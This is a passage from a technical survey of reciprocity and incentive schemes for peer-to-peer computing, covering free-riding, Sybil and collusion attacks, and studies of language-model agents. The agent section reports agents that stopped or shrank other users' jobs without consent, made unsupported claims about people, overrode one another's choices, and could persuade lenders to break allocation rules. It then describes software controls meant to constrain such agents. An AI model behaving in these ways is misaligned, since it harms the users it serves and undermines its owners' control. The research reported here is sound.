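Peers can also keep exchanging favours and use payment only to settle any remaining imbalance. Lakhani, Babaei and colleagues (2024), in *Altruism, reciprocity, and tokens to reward forwarding data*, analyse such a scheme, called Tit-for-Token and modelled on the Swarm storage network. Each pair of peers keeps a private balance in which favours in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond a set limit, the debtor must pay in tokens unless the creditor forgives the debt.

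With a limit of 100 units, the three-peer cycle would run for ten rounds without payment. A would then pay B, B would pay C and C would pay A. These three payments would settle 30 favours and leave each peer with as many tokens as it started with. The peers would need a shared record only for those three payments.

The limit determines how much a free-rider can take from each partner before it has to pay. Lakhani and colleagues found that tolerating free-riders had a noticeable cost. Income can also become concentrated. In their simulations, some peers acted as gateways for outside users, and the gateways' neighbours earned far more than other peers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one peer earns almost everything, was 0.66, but it fell to 0.16 when gateways changed their neighbours regularly.

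If two sites' needs balance, such a scheme remains favour exchange, and they may never have to pay each other. A site that only borrows has to buy everything above the limit, so the scheme becomes a market for that site once it reaches the limit.

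## Resisting false identities, collusion and peers that stop cooperating

The rules described so far work best when each peer keeps one name, reports its dealings honestly and behaves consistently. A peer can often gain by doing otherwise. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) simulates several such attacks with one model, so the defences can be compared fairly directly.

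### The game and the reciprocative rule

In the model, every peer makes one request and receives one request per round. If the provider helps, the requester gains 7 and the provider loses 1. If the provider ignores the request, both get 0. If everyone helps, each peer therefore gains a net 6 per round. Peers can't tell who has refused them, because a provider can stay silent. Tit-for-tat requires peers to know about refusals, so Feldman and colleagues use a rule that counts only the favours peers have done.

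They define a peer's generosity, g, as the amount of service it has provided divided by the amount it has consumed. When peer i asks peer j for help, j agrees with probability

P = min(1, g(i)/g(j)).

Suppose i has provided 30 units and consumed 60, while j has provided 40 and consumed 50. Their generosities are 0.5 and 0.8, so j helps i with probability 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Without the division by g(j), two peers with a generosity of 0.5 would refuse each other half the time, although they are equally generous.

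At the start of each simulation, a third of the peers always helped, a third never helped and a third used this reciprocative rule. From time to time, peers switched to whichever strategy seemed to score best. When peers used only their own records, a network of 60 settled at a score of 3.7, but one of 120 fell to 0.5. By the formulas given earlier, two peers in the larger network had a 99% chance of meeting again, and cooperation needed only 25%. The score probably fell because free-riding could spread before the ledgers filled. A given pair met about once in 60 rounds, while peers reconsidered their strategy about once in 20.

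Peers did much better when they sent requests to peers they had helped or been helped by before. This made private records work in large networks, as long as few peers left. Shared history, in which everyone can see everyone's dealings, still worked when a tenth of the peers left every round, but it also lets peers lie about one another.

### How to treat strangers

Feldman and colleagues simulated free-riders that took a new name after every transaction. When reciprocators always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely, because a free-rider could get full service indefinitely.

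A policy of never helping strangers worked only when peers shared their histories and the network started with some peers who helped unconditionally. Shared history let peers see that a newcomer had already helped somebody else. With private records, the policy failed because all peers begin as strangers and nobody would do the first favour. The Network of Favors avoids this deadlock by lending strangers the machines that nobody else wants.

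An entry cost deters identity-changing only if it is at least as large as what a free-rider can take under one name. If a free-rider can take only a single favour worth 7, an entry cost of 7 is enough, and an honest newcomer who earns 6 a round recovers it within two rounds. But if a free-rider can take a first favour from each of 100 lenders, the entry cost must be 700, and the honest newcomer needs 117 rounds. Feldman and Chuang point out that such a penalty falls on every newcomer, and that the alternative is a trusted authority that gives each participant one irreplaceable identity. Some networks impose the entry cost by making newcomers solve a computational puzzle. This is a weak barrier in a network for sharing processors, because a free-rider may be able to solve the puzzle on borrowed machines.

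Feldman and colleagues propose that each peer adapt to how strangers have treated it. The peer keeps a ratio r of the services strangers have provided to the services they have consumed, and helps the next stranger with probability r. Before each update, it rescales the two counts to total k = 10, so that recent behaviour counts for more. If r is 1, the counts are five and five, and a stranger consuming one service lowers r to 5/6, or 0.83. If strangers keep consuming without providing anything, r falls to 0.45 after five services, 0.24 after ten and 0.08 after twenty. If a stranger provides a service when r is 0.24, r rises to 0.36.

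With shared history, this policy did as well as never helping strangers until about a tenth of the peers were leaving each round. With private records, it did much better than never helping strangers because it allowed first favours. It also keeps one account for all strangers, so a free-rider doesn't get a separate allowance for each new name. But honest newcomers get less help after a run of free-riders, though in a computing network they can make up for this by lending first.

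### False praise and maximum flow

When peers share records of past favours, free-riders can vouch for one another. Feldman and colleagues had each colluder claim to have received 100 favours from every other colluder it met. Reciprocators that believed these reports kept serving the colluders, and cooperation failed at every network size tested.

The proposed defence is for each peer to count a report only if a chain of favours links it to help the peer has received itself. Picture each favour as a pipe from the giver to the receiver, with a capacity equal to the size of the favour. The maximum flow from B to A is the most that could pass from B to A through all the pipes together. A then calculates

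B's reputation = min(1, maximum flow from B to A / maximum flow from A to B).

Suppose peers report the following favours, where D, E and F are a clique of free-riders.

| Giver | Receiver | Units | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | 30 | Yes |
| C | A | 20 | Yes |
| A | B | 40 | Yes |
| D, E and F | One another | 100 each way | No |

B has never served A directly, but 20 units can flow from B to A through C. The limit is C's favour to A, which is smaller than B's favour to C. A has given B 40 units, so B's reputation with A is 20/40, or 0.5. Nothing can flow from D, E or F to A, because no member of the clique has done a favour for anyone outside it. Their reputation with A is zero, and it would stay at zero even if they claimed a million favours instead of 100.

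The clique can get around this if one member does some real work. Suppose D does 5 units of work for C. A flow of 5 can then reach A from D, and also from E and F by way of D. Feldman and colleagues call D a mole. They expect moles to give up, because a mole does all the work while the rest of the clique benefits.

That argument fails if one owner runs all three identities. The owner does best by reporting only favours from E and F to D. F then has a path to A, but A has no path to F, so whatever E takes from A doesn't count against F. Each extra identity gets a standing of 5 from the same 5 units of work. PledgeRoute, the debt-transfer system described earlier, prevents this because each transfer uses up the debts along the chain.

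Peers can also send false reports about honest peers, for example by reporting that they never received a favour. When two reports conflict, Feldman and colleagues have the evaluating peer accept the report from whichever party is closer to it in the graph, and ignore the disputed favour if both are equally close. An attacker can then damage only peers that are further from the evaluator than the attacker is.

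The main drawback is the amount of computation. In the worst case, the time to find a maximum flow grows with the cube of the number of peers, so a network ten times as large can take up to a thousand times as long. Feldman and colleagues limited the average work per calculation, so peers sometimes found no flow where one existed. Cooperation declined as the network grew, but it lasted to larger sizes than with private records, even with a third of the peers colluding.

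To resist false identities, a reputation scheme must use the evaluator's own position in the network. Feldman and Chuang cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no scheme can resist them if it uses only the shape of the graph and the values on its links. An attacker could copy the whole network using false identities, and the scheme would have no basis for preferring the original. Schemes that measure reputation from a fixed peer, including some based on flow, can be safe under certain conditions.

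### Collusion in Maze

Maze was a Chinese file-sharing network whose users earned points by uploading and spent them on downloads. Users with more points moved up the download queues. A central server logged every transfer. Lian, Zhang and colleagues examined a full month of these logs from early 2005, covering 161,000 users and 32 million transfers, in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*.

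Maze users had voted for rules that awarded more points for uploading than they deducted for downloading. An upload earned 1.5 points per megabyte. A download deducted 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes of a file, and the rate fell in steps to 0.1 point beyond 800 megabytes. Two users who each sent the other 10 gigabytes therefore gained at least 5,000 points each, and more if the files were large. One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. Under these rules, each transfer earned the sender about 4,600 points and took about 700 from the receiver.

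New accounts started with 4,096 points, so a user could also open several accounts, have them download from the main account until their points ran out, and then abandon them. Yang and Zhang, in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, had found that the points generally worked as an incentive but also led the more selfish users to change identities.

Lian and colleagues looked for four signs of collusion: repeated uploads of the same content, pairs that traded mostly with each other, many accounts on few machines, and uploads concentrated on one machine. Of 28,000 pairs with traffic in both directions, 73 had sent more to each other than to everyone else. The researchers could not prove intent, and their searches sometimes flagged the wrong people. The search for repeated content flagged the network's biggest uploader, who was probably innocent. Colluders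 could also evade that search by changing a single bit in a file.

The researchers then applied EigenTrust to the same logs. It bases a peer's score on the scores of those who have downloaded from it, and gives extra weight to a few trusted users. One suspected colluder had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, of which 29 went to partners in the scheme. An upload of 734 kilobytes to a trusted user multiplied the suspect's score by eight and moved it from 1,905th place to 334th. Users at one university got low scores because the university as a whole downloaded far more from outside than it uploaded, even though some of them had contributed heavily to other users on campus.

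Purely private records would have avoided both errors, but Maze was too large for them. *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat*, by Lian, Peng and colleagues, reports that a month of private records covered only about 2% of a peer's uploads. The rest went to users the peer knew nothing about. The paper proposes a compromise in which peers serve their direct partners first, then their partners' partners, and use the EigenTrust score only for everybody else. If half of A's downloads came from B and a tenth of B's came from C, C gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in A's second-level ranking. In a simulation based on the most popular files, the two levels together covered about 60% of traffic. Peers would have to exchange roughly a megabyte of records a day to calculate the second level themselves.

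Lian and colleagues expect similar collusion in any system where a transfer can create points. A designer can remove this opportunity by deducting from the borrower exactly as many points as the lender gains, and by giving new accounts no points. The problem doesn't arise in a direct ledger, because favours between D and E don't change what A owes either of them.

### Peers that build up credit and then stop

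A peer with a good record can stop lending and keep borrowing on its reputation. Someone who steals the peer's identity can do the same. Feldman and colleagues call such peers traitors. When simulated peers kept their records for ever, cooperation lasted until about round 600. Then one collaborator stopped helping and got a high score, others copied it, and cooperation collapsed. When peers forgot old dealings or gave them less weight, they soon detected traitors and cooperation stayed high.

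The reciprocative rule is especially vulnerable to peers that stop cooperating because it uses the ratio of favours provided to favours consumed. Suppose a peer has provided 1,000 favours and consumed 1,000 when it stops helping. Lenders with a generosity of 1 still grant half its requests after it has consumed another 1,000. If they count only the last 100 rounds, its past help drops out of their records within 100 rounds, so at one request per round it gets fewer than 100 favours. A ledger of balances limits the loss without discarding old records, since the peer's balance is already zero when it stops.

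Short memory reduces the number of peers a lender can recognise. In the earlier example of 1,000 peers, each pair meets about once in 1,000 rounds. If peers remember 100 rounds, each has records of only about 95 others. Memory must also cover a full cycle of busy and quiet periods, so a designer who uses ratios has to accept that a traitor can exploit them for about one cycle.

### Clients that upload as little as possible

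A peer can also follow the protocol's message formats but contribute only what brings a return. *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, by Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, describes BitTyrant, a program they built to do this. As the auction example showed, a peer gains nothing by uploading faster than a slot requires. In their model, a peer uploading to a neighbour at 100 kilobytes per second could slow to 15 and lose only 1% of its chance of a return, but slowing further to 10 would reduce the chance by about 40%.

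BitTyrant searches for this threshold separately with each neighbour. It estimates d, how fast the neighbour will upload to it, and u, how fast it must upload in return. Every ten seconds it ranks its neighbours by d/u and serves them in that order until it has used up its capacity. It raises u by 20% if a neighbour doesn't reciprocate, and lowers it by 10% if the neighbour has reciprocated for three rounds in a row.

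Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside a standard program on 114 public downloads, limiting both programs' uploads to 128 kilobytes per second. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter were at least twice as fast.

When all 350 computers in a test network used BitTyrant and still uploaded at full capacity, downloads became faster overall because fast peers found suitable partners sooner. Downloads slowed when fast peers withheld the capacity that brought them no return. The slowest peers then took 733 seconds on average, compared with 314 when fast peers uploaded at full capacity. Even peers that could upload at 100 kilobytes per second took 190 seconds instead of 108. Much of BitTorrent's speed had therefore come from fast users giving more than they needed to.

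Other programs upload nothing. In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues showed that their program BitThief could download entire files without contributing any real data, even when no user with a complete copy was online. In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues modified a standard program to ask for new neighbours every 15 seconds and connect to all of them. This gave it more chances at the random slots and helped it find users who had the whole file. It finished faster than the unmodified program in 12 of 15 public downloads, each run once. The researchers also tested different proportions of free-riders among about 300 computers, with these average download times in seconds:

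| Free-riders | Free-riders' time | Other users' time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

Free-riders kept all of their upload capacity and, while they were few, finished downloading no later than cooperative users. Free-riding stopped being faster when free-riders made up about 40% of users, by which point everyone's downloads were taking much longer. Free-riders that also disconnected and reconnected to erase their records took slightly longer to download, at 852 seconds instead of 823 when they made up 10% of users. Sirivianos and colleagues suggest that reconnecting interfered with the random slots through which cooperative users find one another.

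As a defence, Sirivianos and colleagues propose limiting how many neighbours a client can have. A shared formula would determine each client's permitted partners from its network address and the time, so any peer could check whether a client was allowed to connect. The server that introduces users would have to send every client regular membership updates, and they had not yet tested whether it could handle the load.

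Proportional response removes the threshold that BitTyrant exploits. A ledger of balances has no such threshold either, because for each processor-hour a lab withholds from a partner, the partner owes the lab one hour less.

### Splitting into several identities

*Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* (2023) proves that, under proportional response, a peer cannot gain by misreporting its capacity, by cutting off some of its partners, or by doing both. The proof doesn't cover a peer that poses as several peers.

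A peer that creates false identities can increase its intake, but at most twofold. *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proved this for every network. *Agent incentives of strategic behavior in resource exchange* (2019) had already established the same limit for networks without loops. The best previous limit for networks in general was threefold, according to Wicht and colleagues.

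The proof concerns the incentive ratio, which is the most a peer can receive by splitting into false identities divided by what it receives under one name, in the network where that ratio is largest. *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange* (2022), a poster on the same result, describes the attack. The peer divides its fixed capacity among false identities and connects each to some of its real partners, but the false identities do not trade with one another.

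Suppose four peers have 10 units each and can trade only with their neighbours in the line A–B–D–C. If all are honest, A and B exchange 10 units, D and C exchange 10, and everyone has a fairness ratio of 1. Now D splits into two identities. D1 has 1 unit and trades only with C, while D2 has 9 units and trades only with B.

| Peer | Receives when D uses one name | Receives when D splits |
|---|---|---|
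| A | 10 | 5.3 |
| B | 10 | 19 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 14.7 |

C has no other partner, so it gives D1 all 10 of its units in return for one. B receives 10 units from A and 9 from D2, and returns 5.3 to A and 4.7 to D2. This raises D's total by 47%, to 14.7 units. If A and B had 90 units each, D would receive 18.2, and it could get closer to 20 by giving D1 less.

D doesn't need false identities for this. It could ignore the rule under its own name and give 1 unit to C and 9 to B, with the same result. D has an advantage because C lacks alternatives. If all four peers could trade with one another, this split would gain D nothing. Giving small peers several partners protects them from both this attack and the lopsided fairness ratios described earlier.

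A factor of two is the worst case over all networks, so the typical gain may be much smaller. The limit applies when one peer attacks, all others follow the rule, and exchanges have settled into equilibrium. It doesn't cover capacity that peers set aside for strangers, such as the 20% that PropShare uses to try new neighbours. A peer with many identities could collect a large part of that capacity. The limit also doesn't apply to BitTorrent itself, because its equal slots work differently from proportional response, although Cheng and colleagues describe BitTorrent as using that rule.

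In the Network of Favors, false identities are useful mainly when a lender chooses at random between peers ranked at zero. If a dishonest peer asks under nine names and an honest newcomer asks under one, the newcomer's chance of getting the machine falls from a half to a tenth. The lender can reduce the damage by treating all strangers as one group, or by using a history term to rank established partners above strangers.

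Reputation systems vary in how well they resist false identities. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) simulated a network whose peers rank one another by certificates, with false identities making up as much as 67% of it. False identities that each had a certificate with only one peer gave the attacker no advantage. When they exchanged certificates with one another and with the attacker, the group ranked on average 12% higher than it deserved. For this, the attacker had to keep all the false identities running and connected to honest peers.

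The table below compares the attacks across the three kinds of record.

| Attack | Direct ledgers | Third-party reputation | Transferable credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing identity | No gain in ranking if scores stop at zero, but each name can take leftover capacity | Escapes bad reports, so lenders must limit what strangers get | Brings a new starting allowance, if there is one |
| False praise | No effect | Can defeat global scores; maximum flow requires real work for outsiders, though several identities can reuse it | No effect unless transfers create credits, as in Maze |
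| Building credit, then stopping | Limited to the balance owed, but larger if lenders use ratios | Can last a long time unless old reports lose weight | Limited to the credits the peer holds |
| Giving just enough | Works against equal slots, but not against balances | Works where any score above a threshold earns full service | Little gain if each payment matches the work done |
| Using several identities | More chances in random draws; at most double the intake under proportional response | Provides the accomplices for false praise | Multiplies starting allowances and may outvote honest record-keepers |

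## Reciprocity among learning agents and language-model agents

Under every rule described so far, including Sen's, a designer decides in advance how a peer responds to its partners. An owner could instead leave those responses to software that learns from its results, or to a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. Such an agent could consider things a ledger leaves out, such as how urgent a job is. But it might also fail to return favours, or other agents might persuade it to break the rules.

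### Why independent learners stop helping

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. When two such programs learn independently while playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up refusing to help each other. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe the well-known weakness that each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings.

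A small model shows how this happens. Suppose B helps A with probability p in each round, and A returns each favour in the next round with probability s. As before, a favour costs c and brings b, and w is the probability of another round. The average payoffs per round are

A: p(b − wsc)

B: p(wsb − c).

For any given p, A earns more by lowering s, because returning a favour reduces its payoff. B earns more by raising p as long as s is above c/(wb), which is 0.11 when c/b = 0.1 and w = 0.9. If s starts at 0.5, B helps more at first, while A returns fewer and fewer favours. Once s falls below 0.11, B cuts back as well and eventually stops. Both learners end up with nothing, although each always moves towards a higher payoff given the other's current behaviour.

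### Two remedies

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, changes what a learner tries to improve. Instead of maximising its payoff against B's current behaviour, A maximises its payoff against B's behaviour after B's next learning step. In the small model, B changes p by η(wsb − c), where η is the size of its steps. A higher s makes B raise p further, which benefits A. This benefit outweighs the cost of returning more favours if

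ηb(b − wsc) > cp.

With b = 1, c = 0.1, w = 0.9 and both probabilities at 0.5, A gains by raising s if η is above about 0.05. An agent therefore benefits from returning favours only if its partner adapts fast enough.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of learners 50 times on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners ended up refusing to cooperate, while LOLA learners came close to tit-for-tat. The basic LOLA method requires access to the partner's internal settings, though a later version estimates them from the partner's behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each learner acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself. Labs that each own their machines would seldom know how their partners' software learns, or whether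 it learns at all.

The other remedy is to build reciprocity into the agent. According to Foerster and colleagues, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a fully cooperative policy and an uncooperative one for the same task, then had the agent switch between them to encourage its partner to cooperate. This extends tit-for-tat to tasks in which helping takes a series of actions. Foerster and colleagues object that the method is less general because its reciprocity comes from a hand-written rule. Such a rule has an advantage in a favour-exchange network, because owners can inspect it and predict what it will do.

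### Exploitation among reciprocators

Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, simulated evolving agents with different reciprocal preferences and found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. Some populations went through unstable cycles of changing preferences, while others formed hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited the rest.

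One way this could happen in the small model is for A to hold s at 0.2, since B gains from helping whenever s is above 0.11. For each favour B does, A then nets 0.98b and B nets 0.08b. B is still better off than with no exchange, so it will accept these terms if it has no better partner.

A ledger of balances makes this harder, because A soon owes B so much that B serves it last. But if B has no other partners, B still serves A, so B needs a lending limit to protect itself.

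### How far language models respond to their partners

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They ran 10,000 games in five languages and at ten payoff sizes, telling each player to be either cooperative or selfish. They then calculated how each choice depended on the previous round.

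In all five models, the player's own last move had a larger effect than its partner's. The difference was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and much larger for GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B. In Qwen, the partner's effect was negative, so a player was less likely to help after its partner had helped.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent helps with the following probabilities.

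| Agent's own last move | Partner helped last time | Partner refused last time |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Refused | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The agent's own last move changes its probability of helping by 0.5, and its partner's last move changes it by 0.2. In a long game, this agent helps a partner that always helps 80% of the time, and a free-rider 40% of the time. Its partner therefore does better by helping only if c is below 0.4b, whereas with a tit-for-tat player c can be almost as high as b. If the two columns were swapped, the partner effect would be negative, as in Qwen, and the agent would help the free-rider 80% of the time and the partner that always helps 40%.

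Han and colleagues also found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often the models cooperated. This should make no difference, because the game stays the same, just as a debt does when a lab records it in minutes instead of hours. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the multiplier. Claude's rate was the steadiest of the five, ranging from 37% to 45%.

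Instructions were unreliable too. At the two smallest payoff sizes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every size. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the expected pattern in four other models. Aggressive strategies cooperated with one another 0% to 41% of the time, compared with 88% to 100% for neutral ones. An owner therefore needs to test an instruction in the setting where the agent will use it.

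Han and colleagues' players knew the game would end after ten rounds, which weakens the incentive to reciprocate. But a longer game may not change much. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models' cooperation hardly changed with w, the probability of another round, on which direct reciprocity depends. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models playing against 240 classical strategies were more responsive, adjusting within a few rounds when a partner changed strategy.

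Some models also withhold help to bargain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote during tasks where agents lost nothing by helping. Agents in some weaker groups first asked for what they needed and shared only in return, while agents in the successful groups met others' requests first. In a new network, waiting to receive first would cause the deadlock that the Network of Favors avoids by lending to strangers.

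### Telling generous partners from extortionate ones

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open-weight models play against four fixed programs, two generous and two extortionate. The generous programs sustained mutual help, while the extortionate ones took advantage of a partner that kept helping. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Its score was the rate at which it helped the generous programs minus the rate at which it helped the extortionate ones, so a score near zero means that the model helped both kinds about equally often.

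The three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, averaged 0.29. Qwen3-8B scored 0.53, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 0.33 and Olmo-3-7B-Think 0.02. Two models without this step, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, averaged −0.03. Llama was more likely to help after a partner had exploited it than after both had helped.

Qwen sometimes refused to help when cooperation would have earned it more points, and its written reasoning shows why. The game gave each agent 3 points for mutual help and 1 for mutual refusal. If only one agent helped, it got 0 and the one that refused got 5. Qwen's reasoning treated the probability that its partner would help, p, as unaffected by Qwen's own choice. Helping would then earn 3p on average and refusing 4p + 1, so refusing scored higher for every value of p. Independent learners make the same mistake when they treat a partner's behaviour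 as fixed.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in one round might not give the highest total. Qwen's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while Llama's did not improve. One sentence in a prompt can therefore strongly affect whether a capable agent reciprocates. A ledger-based protocol distinguishes the two kinds of partner by comparing two totals, so the wording of a request does not affect the result.

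### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect reciprocity in a donation game where no pair met twice. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and were instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff. After each round, the recipient could send everyone a message about how the donor had behaved.

Suppose agents help only those who have never refused anyone. A donor that helps loses c now and gains b in the next round, when it is the recipient. If it values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, each cycle is worth γb − c to it. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b, provided that the messages are truthful. Without messages, only the recipient would know about a refusal, so an agent would always do better by refusing.

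Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99 and ran the game five times with each of eight models. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 |
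| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |

Gossip had a large effect on every model, but the games were short. An agent's reputation score was the number of times it had helped minus the number of times it had refused. Scores ran from −4 to 4, so each agent made only about four decisions as a donor. Universal refusal is also a stable outcome of this game, which may help explain why some models' results varied widely between runs.

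The researchers then added agents that tried to exploit the others. When one agent always refused, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. When two agents refused everyone, praised each other and made false accusations, most models still earned more than the attackers. Agents partly protected themselves by comparing reports with their own experience, though this gives weaker protection than a direct ledger.

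When Zhu and colleagues reduced the reports from full messages to a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages.

Agents must also agree on whether refusing a free-rider is bad behaviour. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports how 21 older models judged 43,200 examples of people helping or refusing to help. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about refusing people with bad reputations.

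Pires and colleagues tested these standards in a simulated population. Under Llama 3.3 70B's standard, refusing to help people with bad reputations was good and helping them was bad. This produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same view of each member's reputation, but almost none when members formed their own opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's standard depended mainly on whether someone had helped, and it produced moderate cooperation in both cases. A network that relies on agents' judgements should therefore specify how agents should judge a refusal, especially if it has no shared record.

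### Agents that share computing capacity

In the experiments described so far, agents played for points. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to a working system by giving agents a simulated computing budget and tools for managing jobs. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of model output. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (units of text), but the budget was 100 million, a contention (demand divided by budget) of 2.9.

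Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent acting for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The following table shows the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | One agent for all users | One agent each, able to send messages | One agent each, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
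| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In teams that could send messages, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as team size grew from 4 to 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a high group score can hide harm to individual users.

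An extra agent that directed the others improved results at every team size. Like any central scheduler, it needs every owner's consent. The experiment did not test reciprocity, because the budget had no particular owner and agents could not earn priority by lending. In OurGrid, a borrower cannot stop another borrower's tasks, because each lender controls its own machines.

Agents can also waste capacity by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two simulated servers. One server recovered from a failure while an out-of-date report still listed it as down. In one test, nine agents remained, and one server could complete six jobs and the other two. The researchers told the agents that the recovered server could stay up, then showed them that it had just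 completed a job. In all 24 cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the larger server, so the group completed six jobs instead of eight.

Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread out the requests and increased completions with two other models. OurGrid has less need for such numbers because borrowers broadcast their requests and lenders then approach them.

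These two studies simulated their servers and budgets, so they do not show how agents would treat an owner's actual machines. WWW.Serve's tests do not show this either, because they fixed how often servers accepted outside work. SwarmHarness has not yet been tested.

### Putting a fixed ledger around the agent

These results support dividing the work between ordinary software and the agent. The software records favours, ranks borrowers and assigns machines, and the agent cannot change the software's totals or decisions. The agent chooses which of its owner's jobs to submit and when.

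The closest evidence for such a design comes from another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, in which agents acting as personal assistants placed group orders or bookings. The agents often completed an order before reading a message that should have changed it. Written rules against this improved results, but agents continued to override one another's choices. The researchers then reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The outcome was consistent with the user's request in 73% of Opus 5's reruns and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

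Instructions alone can sometimes be enough. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than a single agent's. But the patients' agents had no reason to evade those instructions. A borrower's agent may gain by persuading a lender to ignore its ranking of borrowers.

In the four-lab example, such persuasion could make free-riding better for D than lending. D lends nothing, and it receives 80 processor-hours a day if the others follow the ranking strictly, or 120 if they always split capacity equally. Suppose the other labs let agents allocate their machines, and D's agent persuades them to split capacity equally in a fraction q of the contested cases. D then receives 80 + 40q processor-hours a day. With v at 0.1, D would net 108 by lending, so free-riding becomes its better policy once q exceeds 0.7.

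The comparison of averages is much more sensitive. The free-rider share passes the limit of 0.225 once q exceeds 0.025, or one success in 40. Owners who copy whichever policy seems to do better might then stop lending. Persuasion can also be dishonest. In the group orders, a judging model found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

If software makes the allocation, q is zero and the ledger fully protects against persuasion. The agent still controls what its owner's peer sends to others, and it could misuse that control in several ways.

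| What the agent controls | Possible misuse | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Reserving machines it doesn't need, or cancelling tasks before the lender charges for them | Drop requests that bring no tasks, and charge for cancelled work |
| Reported need | Exaggerating to get a larger share | Ignore stated need when dividing capacity between equally ranked peers |
| Promises | Offering future help in return for priority now | Change the ranking only after a completed favour |
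| Offers | Advertising capacity and then withdrawing it | Give credit only for work received |
| Returned results | Sending invented answers to earn credit | Use probe tasks or duplicate execution |
| Identities | Creating new keys to escape a record or enter a draw several times | Stop rankings at zero and treat all strangers as one group |

It is easy to overlook that borrowers can exaggerate their need. Suppose a lender has 60 processor-hours and two equally ranked borrowers need 80 each. If the lender divides the hours in proportion to stated need, each borrower gets 30, but one that claims to need 240 gets 45. If the lender splits the hours equally, a borrower gains nothing by exaggerating.

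These protections work for the owner who runs the ledger, but they can't force another lab to repay, because that lab can change its own software or let its agent understate what it owes. The lab's partners would still have their own records and would serve it last once its credit ran out.

A fixed ledger also takes no account of urgency, whereas a single agent acting for everyone can consider it. Each lab's agent can partly make up for this by building up credit before a deadline. In the preceding weeks, it can lend more and hold back routine jobs, so that the lab ranks higher with its partners when it needs their machines.

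## Running a protocol and recognising failure

The Network of Favors went into daily use in December 2004, when OurGrid opened to any lab that downloaded its software. Experience with OurGrid and similar systems shows which failures an operator is likely to meet, though few of these systems measured free-riding directly.

### OurGrid's record

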